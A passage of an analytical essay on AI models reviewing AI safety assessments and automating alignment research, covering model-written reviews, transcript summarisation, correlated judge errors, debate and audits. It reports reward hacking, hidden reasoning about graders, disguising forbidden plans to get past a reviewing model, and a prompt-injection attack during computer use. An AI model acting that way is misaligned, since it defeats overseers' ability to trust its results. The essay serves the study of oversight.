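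Anthropic also told the model to avoid its earlier reviews. In an earlier run without this instruction, Mythos Preview had found its review of the Opus 4.7 draft and written a very similar one for Opus 4.8. The precaution makes sense, because a copied review adds almost no evidence. Anthropic therefore ran the review more than once and published one version.

### Four favourable reviews

All four reviews concluded that the draft was fair, but each also listed limitations.

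| Model assessed | Reviewer | Main limitations the reviewer raised |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Some opening points milder than the details; time pressure; limited evidence from internal use |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No direct test for gaming the training process; one behaviour split between two sections; one claim to confirm |
| Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | No full account of problems fixed during development, or of the decisions behind some regressions |
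| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model directs other agents; understated measurements of overconfidence |

*Opus 4.7.* The essay *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, written on the day of the card's release, quotes much of the first review. Mythos Preview found that the draft disclosed the three issues that had received the most attention internally. One was that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal sense of being tested. But Mythos Preview also found that some opening bullet points were "milder" than the detailed sections or the language researchers had used during the work.

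The essay's quotations from the card show a similar difference. In the detailed section, Anthropic called the results of the suppression experiment "moderately concerning" because some of the model's honesty might depend on its sense of being tested. In the executive summary, it reported a slightly larger increase in deception than in earlier models and called the effect "modest overall". Someone who read only the summary would not learn why the effect worried the researchers.

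Mythos Preview also wrote that the team had worked under "real time pressure" and would have liked more time to explain the results on test awareness. According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic broadly agreed with the review.

Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about how to satisfy the grader, the program or model that scores its answers during training, instead of doing what the task intended. Anthropic concluded that this hadn't led to more unwanted behaviour. Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process, so the conclusion needed a clearer caveat.

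A model's review of a real safety assessment included doubts about what its tests measured. This is encouraging, though the point may have come from the staff discussions. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

Mythos Preview's review also included a request for the authors to confirm that a claim about late training was based on a check of the version they were releasing. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" but didn't mention this check in its published reply.

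In the third review, which covered Mythos 5, Mythos Preview mistakenly wrote about "my alignment properties", as though it were the model under assessment. Anthropic left the mistake in the published review and pointed it out. It also thought the review's tone was slightly warmer than Mythos Preview's accompanying list of possible concerns seemed to justify. The system card doesn't print that list beside the review, so readers see the favourable opinion without all the concerns.

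The fourth review, of the Opus 5 assessment, was probably the most useful. Mythos 5 reported that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without checking them. Mythos 5 also found that the section on trial use understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. An outside reader could hardly have noticed either problem, because the missing information was in the company's internal records.

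### Did Anthropic act on the criticism?

The Opus 5 review ends, "We made revisions in response to this review," but that sentence is part of the text Mythos 5 suggested, presumably before anyone had responded. In its reply, Anthropic mentioned only plans to analyse settings with several agents and develop new measures of overconfidence.

The published section on trial use mentions unsupported claims "often followed by theatrical retractions", but gives no figures for how often they occurred. It's unclear whether the draft already included this description.

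There is better evidence that Anthropic responded to Mythos 5's other point, a recommendation to acknowledge that its automated tests gave little coverage to settings with several agents. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called this coverage "relatively thin". The July review may have contributed to that admission, although Anthropic attributes its growing interest in such blind spots to recent incidents that its tests hadn't caught.

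### Reading over a million transcripts

Anthropic also uses models to read far more material than its staff could. In one set of tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, it had another model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

The largest body of evidence about a new model comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it attempts tasks and learns from the scores. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of these attempts. Opus 4.7 summarised them recursively, first in parts and then by summarising the summaries. The system also rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers reviewed these summaries and related transcripts.

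For Opus 5, Anthropic covered about 1.5 million attempts, using Opus 4.8 to summarise them. Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked their noteworthy claims.

The method can find rare and subtle behaviour. It showed that in roughly 0.1% of attempts, Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. It also found cases in which Opus 5 gave a different answer from the one it had reached privately. In one case, which a summary could easily have left out, Opus 5 repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its reasoning, then submitted 0.82 without explanation.

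But these successes can't show how much the summaries missed. Suppose a model deletes a failing test and then reports that its code works. That detail could disappear at several points:

1. The summary of the transcript reports that the model fixed the code, but leaves out the deleted test.
2. If the first summary includes the deletion, a summary of many transcripts may still drop it because the other attempts were normal.
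3. The system rates the resulting summary as unremarkable.
4. Researchers see no reason to open the original transcript.

A mistake in the first summary is especially hard to recover from, because every later step relies on it. Merging summaries can also introduce errors, as Hirsch and colleagues found with TrajectoryKit.

Reading complete transcripts at random is one way to find such omissions, but it takes a large sample to catch rare behaviour. If the 400 Opus 5 transcripts were a random sample, the chance that at least one contained a behaviour present in 0.1% of attempts would be:

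1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

So even a perfect reader would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. Claude models also did the full reading, and could have missed the same things as the summariser.

Anthropic examined Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model sometimes reasoned about graders without writing this in the transcript. Better summaries of the transcript can't recover that reasoning.

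### What an outside critic noticed

An outside critic of the Opus 4.8 card considered it unusually thorough and honest, but argued that some of its conclusions were more confident than the evidence allowed. In an objection about unwritten reasoning, the critic compared two of Anthropic's estimates. About 0.5% of sampled attempts showed signs of exploiting the grader in the model's internal activity, but only about 0.1% showed them in its written reasoning. The comparison is loose, because the higher figure depended on how the researchers phrased the question and included cases they considered benign.

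The critic also objected that the evaluators were too closely related to Opus 4.8, the model being assessed. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well the newer model followed Anthropic's written principles, and a version of Opus 4.7 helped run the automated behavioural tests. Models from one family have similar training and tend to reason in similar ways, so when two of them agree that some behaviour is harmless, they may share the same mistaken assumption.

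Anthropic had acknowledged that Opus 4.7's scores might reflect its biases, and pointed to tests of whether Claude models favour work labelled as Claude's. The critic rightly replied that changing the label can reveal favouritism but not shared errors. If the grader and the model it grades both treat it as acceptable for an agent to reuse a password it happens to find, the grader will approve of that behaviour whichever company's name is on the transcript.

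The table compares the critic's objections with Mythos Preview's published review of the same card.

| Issue | Mythos Preview | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|
| No direct test for gaming the training process | Raised it | Agreed, after reading the review |
| Early stopping, described in two unconnected places | Raised it | Didn't raise it |
| Unwritten reasoning about graders | Praised its disclosure | Argued that it weakens the conclusions |
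| Possible effect of test awareness on results | Praised its disclosure | Argued that it weakens the conclusions |
| Evaluators from the same model family | Didn't raise it | Raised it |
| Weaker resistance to attacks during computer use | Not part of the draft it reviewed | Raised it |

The early-stopping problem was that Opus 4.8 sometimes quit a task and presented this as principled, while its internal activity suggested it had registered that this was a shortcut. Mythos Preview had information that staff had discussed this a good deal, and it recommended that the draft connect the two pieces of evidence. The critic had no access to information about how prominent the issue was inside the company.

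The critic focused more on whether the evidence justified the verdict. On test awareness, for example, Mythos Preview credited Anthropic for admitting the problem, while the critic asked how much confidence should remain after the admission. Lee and colleagues found a similar split in student projects, where AI agents caught technical errors but missed many weaknesses in the arguments.

The different assignments explain part of this contrast. Mythos Preview was comparing one section with internal records, while the critic read the whole card and so came to discuss attacks during computer use, in which attackers hide instructions on a screen to try to take control of the model. With safeguards on and 200 tries per scenario, attackers succeeded in 8 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8, compared with 2 of 14 against Opus 4.7. Anthropic published these results but, in the critic's view, gave them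 too little attention.

Mythos Preview didn't mention model families, which is suggestive because it belongs to the family in question. But it was writing a short public summary, so the omission doesn't show that it overlooked the issue. The critic also accepted that outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs made Anthropic less dependent on its own models.

### Could these reviews have caught a serious mistake?

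The Opus 5 assessment relied even more heavily on one model. Mythos 5 scored Opus 5's behaviour in about 3,200 sessions of Anthropic's automated tests, then reviewed the section that reported those scores.

If Mythos 5, as judge, had failed to detect some form of deception, the scores would have looked good, and staff who relied on them might have written reassuring messages. Comparing the draft with those messages would then have revealed no discrepancy. A competitor's model might detect the deception if it makes different errors from Mythos 5, but Anthropic would have to share confidential discussions with it.

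The four favourable verdicts are also hard to interpret, because a good reviewer would approve four honest drafts, but so would a reviewer that approves everything. The specific criticisms show that these reviewers did more than approve, but they don't show how much the reviewers missed. Anthropic could measure how much reviewers miss by removing a known finding from a copy of a draft and checking whether the reviewer notices.

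Anthropic also chose the reviewers, wrote their instructions and decided what to publish. To its credit, it published some awkward details, including the remark about time pressure. But readers can't check the Slack discussions to see whether a review left out something worse.

Even a perfect comparison with internal records can't reveal a problem that the company hasn't found. In July, Mythos 5 reported that the Opus 5 draft didn't misrepresent any of the internal findings that Mythos 5 had checked. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, had caught several recent incidents, including some during cybersecurity evaluations. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because those incidents had made it less certain.

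## What makes model reading and criticism more reliable?

Adding reviewers with different blind spots can compensate for those of a single reviewer. Suppose nine reviewers each miss half of a paper's flaws, independently of one another. The chance that all nine miss a particular flaw is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, so together they would catch about 99.8% of the flaws.

This depends heavily on independence. If the nine reviewers were worth only two independent ones, they would catch 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

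### Nine judges worth two

The figure of two comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 people.

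Kohli then worked out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

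Agreement among the judges was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority verdict was correct for 72.0% of all pairs, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

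Kohli measured verdicts, so the 75% only illustrates how much shared errors could matter when models look for flaws. Flaw-finding also differs from voting because a reviewer who finds a real flaw can add it to the list even if all the others missed it, while a judge who is right can be outvoted.

### Do models from different developers help?

A model from another developer may notice problems that a second copy of the same model would miss, because it was trained on somewhat different data and with somewhat different methods. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

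The benefit is often smaller. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. The table shows their results on 400 pairs.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority verdict correct |
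|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A panel of three leading models from three companies was equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. This fits an earlier finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that more accurate models share more of their errors. Adding small open models made the panel more independent but its verdicts slightly less accurate. A weak judge's errors may be independent simply because it makes many that stronger judges don't.

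Mixing models seems to help more when the task is to find flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, the best single reviewer, found 71. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together found 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. Similarly, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran through OpenAIReview had a joint recall of 83%.

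Rerunning the same model found no additional errors in Litvak's test, but in *FLAWS*, GPT-5 found many errors that another copy had missed. A repeat run may therefore still be worth trying, though it is probably a poor substitute for a different model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares adding a second review by the same model with adding one by another developer's model, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

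The eleven systems in Litvak's results tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. All eleven missed the same seven, which were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left out results they didn't like, but none of the systems did. An omission of this kind would be serious in a safety report, where the missing result might be a failed test.

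Pooling reviews also produces more criticism than people can realistically check. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study needed seven minutes per objection, and at that rate checking the comments on one paper would take more than 40 hours. Merging duplicates would shorten the list, but Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were correct.

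Adding a person may bring more independent judgment than adding another model. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same kinds of task were worth four to six independent votes. Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers and AI systems commented on largely different paragraphs of the same papers.

### Models that assist human reviewers

OpenAI researchers ran an early test of this combination in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), training models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped when people had written the summaries to mislead, which is encouraging for checking the work of deceptive AI systems.

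Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find mistakes in code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other programmers did, even though those reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When programmers started from its critique and edited it, they caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They removed the model's comments more often than they added their own, so they mainly improved precision, while the model found most of the real bugs.

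Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the largest trial of this kind, run at ICLR 2025, in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews to receive suggestions from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The suggestions were about the review, not the paper. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to Llama 3.

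Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 pairs. However, these pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

The trial shows that a model can lead busy people to write clearer criticism. It doesn't show that they found more flaws, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new objections. The papers' acceptance rates didn't change significantly.

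NeurIPS designed a more direct test for its 2026 conference. The test randomly assigns participating reviewers to review each paper without a model, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and structured guidance. Comparing the groups could show whether a model helps reviewers judge a paper or mainly helps them write the review.

AI assistance can also make human reviewers less independent. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too little evidence to rule out chance, but reviewers can easily take the precaution of writing down their own objections before they read the model's.

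### Debate between models

A person who reads one model's critique sees only one side of the argument. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models defend opposite answers before a judge who may know less than either model. They hoped that a model defending a false answer would have to make claims its opponent could expose.

The newest results are fairly encouraging for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one model argued for a single answer and the participant could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

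The gain is modest, since guessing would give 50%. The researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the technology, so the debates had more to correct. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped model judges much less reliably. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven model judges did not do significantly better, as you would expect if the judges shared errors.

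*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge did better with both the proposer and the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers.

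In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working out which side was right. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the same pattern is plausible for human judges.

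Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, so someone who wants help with a paper may not need a full debate.

Both studies used questions with known answers. A judge assessing an objection to a safety plan often has nothing to test and may find a persuasive bad argument hard to reject. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained through debate learned to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes. Fine-tuning judges on expert ratings, as in the Qwen experiment, is one way to improve them and reduce this risk.

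### Quotations, code and proofs

Some checks don't rely on anyone's judgement. If a model has to quote the passage it objects to, a simple program can confirm that the passage is in the paper. The ICLR system had to supply a direct quotation before telling reviewers that they had misread something. As a result, it rarely made such comments, so the rule probably increased precision but reduced recall somewhat.

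A review can quote a paper accurately even when the quotation doesn't support the objection. To address this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, built a system that compares each objection in an existing review with specific evidence in the paper being reviewed. It searches separately for problems the review missed. Their tests suggest that revising the review improved it, since neither extra computation nor shorter output explained the improvement.

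Rerunning code is a stronger check. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. They also cite tests in which automated checkers with access to a program's logs caught nearly all planted execution failures but fewer mismatches between the code and the paper's description.

Researchers can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it, including a language model.

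But models sometimes find shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one audit that rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result. The placeholder is easy to detect, since Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. In another project, 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Lean's list doesn't reveal that kind of shortcut, because the proof is valid and the problem is in what it proves.

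Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In a formalisation of a theory about gases, a human reviewer noticed that a statement was true only because a class of functions it referred to contained nothing except the zero function. A similar mistake in alignment might produce a theorem that every agent of a certain type allows people to shut it down, when the definition of that type covers only agents that cannot do anything. Lean would accept the theorem, even though it would not apply to any useful AI system.

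Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with what the paper claims. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

### How many checks does an audit need?

Even with these precautions, a user needs to know how often the system is wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change.

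Suppose the experts want to be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of accepted claims are wrong. If 3% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random claims would be about 0.97ⁿ. The experts need that chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.97) ≈ 98.4

They need 99 checks without an error. If they find one error, they need about 157 checks in total to support the same conclusion.

The time they need depends on what they check. The table again uses seven minutes per objection and, for a full paper, the three working days that Gusev and Bernal Neira assume.

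| Error rate to rule out | Checks without an error | Time for objections | Time for full papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 hours | 87 working days |
| 3% | 99 | 12 hours | 297 working days |
| 1% | 299 | 35 hours | 897 working days |

A journal can audit individual objections quickly enough to repeat the audit with every new model. Auditing full papers at the 3% level would take one expert more than a year, and by then the model would be out of date.

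The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every error. If they caught only about a third of errors, as the *BMJ* reviewers did, 99 clean checks would rule out only error rates above about 9%, instead of 3%. The average error rate can be low even when the claims that matter most contain many errors, so a company would need a separate sample of the claims its safety decisions depend on.

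Audits are hardest for conceptual claims, where experts may disagree about what counts as an error. Some judgements, such as how important a result is, have no agreed answer. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing these judgements with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated the result. That would take years, and a company deciding whether to release a system can't wait to see whether the safety argument was right.

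### The research swarms

Gusev and Bernal Neira's project combined several of these remedies. Their agents ran mainly on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and agents using one developer's model checked work produced with the other's. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The agents also proved some of their results in Lean.

The reviews caught at least one major problem. The agents had built a program that calculated lower bounds for optimisation problems and produced certificates that a separate program could check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired the checker, withdrew the claim and rechecked their records, which left 188 accepted bounds. A new run then certified 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but the certificates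 had not justified them.

Agents found and corrected every known error in the project before a person had looked at the work. Their recall is unknown, because nobody knows how many errors there were. Agents did nearly all of the checking, so they found nearly all of the errors anyone could know about. Any error that both developers' models tend to miss would still be there.

Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that they didn't have people independently review the same material, so they can't say whether people would have caught the same errors. They also hadn't checked that the Lean statements matched the claims in the drafts. The work was mostly mathematical and computational, so the agents had more to test than they would in a paper on conceptual alignment.

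The missing comparison with human reviewers is still possible, because the agents kept the old records for the faulty certificates, and the drafts and notes are public. Human experts who hadn't seen the corrections could review a random sample of the early versions. That would show which errors the agents caught that people would have missed, and which errors the agents missed.

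## What does this mean for plans to automate alignment research?

The plan to have AI do alignment research is several years old. Leike (2022), in *alignment mvp*, proposed building an AI system that is aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to work out how to align more capable systems, so that people needn't solve the whole alignment problem themselves. "MVP" stands for "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike worked on OpenAI's alignment team at the time, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out the same goal.

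Leike argued that such a system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. People would only need to recognise good ideas, which Leike finds a lot easier than coming up with them. A future model might produce a million ideas, and people could pick the best, perhaps with help from AI.

This makes the plan depend heavily on the judge that picks the ideas. Suppose one idea in 100 is good, and the judge approves every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of a million ideas, it would approve 10,000 good ones and 49,500 bad ones, so about five in six approved ideas would be bad.

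Carlsmith sets a higher target than Leike did: AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The main reason is that AI may greatly speed up the development of more capable AI, and safety research may fall too far behind if it still has to wait for people, who are slow and few. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people would stop checking the work at that point. They could let the research run and step in when they found a problem, but somebody would still have to find it.

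### Where the plan depends on judgement

Experiments and proofs can replace a good deal of judgement in alignment research, but not all of it.

| Part of the research | What can check it | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker such as Lean | Whether the definitions fit real AI systems |
| Running an experiment | Rerunning the code | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
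| Improving a training method | A benchmark score | Whether a better score means a safer model |
| Reviewing earlier work | Looking up quotations and citations | Which papers matter and what they imply |
| Deciding whether a system is safe | Very little before release | How much all the evidence shows together |

Language models are already useful for the checks in the middle column. The evidence for them is thinnest in the last column. For example, nobody has shown that they reliably notice an invalid measure.

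Carlsmith points out that people can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research. If an AI does well on research problems that people can grade, they may decide to trust it on problems they can't. Most real evaluation mixes the two approaches, as when an editor reads a manuscript and also knows that its author has been reliable before.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic tested part of the plan in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), which gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem similar to supervising AI smarter than humans. In this problem, a weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that made the stronger model much better than the weak one.

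Their score was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scored 60%, the best possible score were 80% and the student reached 75%, the student would have gained 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the best possible one, for a result of 0.75.

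The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

That result is impressive, but the agents had advantages. They worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112. The agents could also invent new methods and submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times.

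The agents abused that freedom. Some did many similar training runs and kept the luckiest, some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without any teaching, and some used the scorer's feedback to work out a few of the correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the work, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

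Some of the agents' ideas also worked on other tasks. Their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set up the trial badly, but they also think the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

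Wen and colleagues found it much quicker to understand and verify the agents' methods than it would have been to invent them. This supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for methods that come with a score.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes.

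The score measured how far a method moved the model from its original result towards a perfect one, across three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from them.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. Methods the researchers selected for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

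Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

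Human guidance made no clear difference either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets reached similar scores. A good first idea seems to matter less when attempts take little effort and can be ranked by score.

In the part of the study closest to Carlsmith's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 agents tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, they found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the final scores came from the same kind of automated audit the agents had been trying to do well on, so this result needs an independent test more than the others do.

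A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, the agent ran the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past a reviewing model. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from these attempts. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it might share some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning.

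### What the scores can't show

The two experiments are encouraging for alignment research whose results can be scored reliably. They are a weak test of reading and criticism, because methods were judged mostly by their scores. If an agent misread a paper or believed a bad argument, the method it built would probably score badly and the agent would try another, without anyone having to notice the mistake.

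Reading earlier research may well have helped the agents. In the August experiment, a separate group of agents first wrote a survey of that research for the others to use. When Chen and colleagues left the survey out of a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. With only one run of each kind, the drop could be due to chance. Even if the survey did help, that wouldn't show that the agents had read the research accurately, because a survey with several misreadings could also be useful.

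People had also done the hardest judging before the agents started. For each August benchmark, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model answers before accepting it. An agent can raise its score on a deception benchmark without learning whether the benchmark measures deception. Anthropic suggests that designing sound evaluations, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

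Anthropic's own summaries show why somebody still has to read the full reports. The August summary says that Claude improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". But an appendix to the technical report shows that the trained models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check flagged none of these drops, but it could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, since that would happen only about once in 1,000 times if drops and gains were equally likely and independent.

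The April summary says the method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 was the agents' most effective. The technical report calls it one of the top methods and gives it a score of 0.78, well below the best result of 0.97. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the best method had failed on a production model, when the researchers had actually tried a different one.

### How honest research could produce a false assurance

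Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They imagine each generation of AIs working with people to study how to align the next. Their argument has five premises.

1. Before each new system joins the work, the company needs an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of how likely the system is to be free of hidden goals. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring.
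2. This estimate depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. The main ones are judging what indirect tests imply and how far they could all be wrong for the same reason.
3. AI researchers that learn from flawed human judgement will make errors that human reviewers don't notice.
4. These errors will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
5. Other sciences can find such errors later, when new results contradict the old ones. In alignment, the contradiction may come from a dangerous system that the company has already released.

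If these premises are right, a company could release a dangerous system because of a convincing assessment that everyone involved had produced in good faith.

The third premise rests on how training works. Suppose we train an AI to do research by rewarding it whenever reviewers approve its paper. It learns to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, but not the ones they miss. After enough training, most of its remaining errors could be ones that reviewers miss, and its papers would look better than they are. More human feedback wouldn't fix this, because it would keep rewarding papers whose errors reviewers miss.

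Bowkis and colleagues give several more reasons for the fourth premise. AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers don't look for those. For example, an agent might give a secret test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model will tend to repeat each other's mistakes. They will also produce far more work than a human team, so reviewers will have to hurry. Some of the agents' arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

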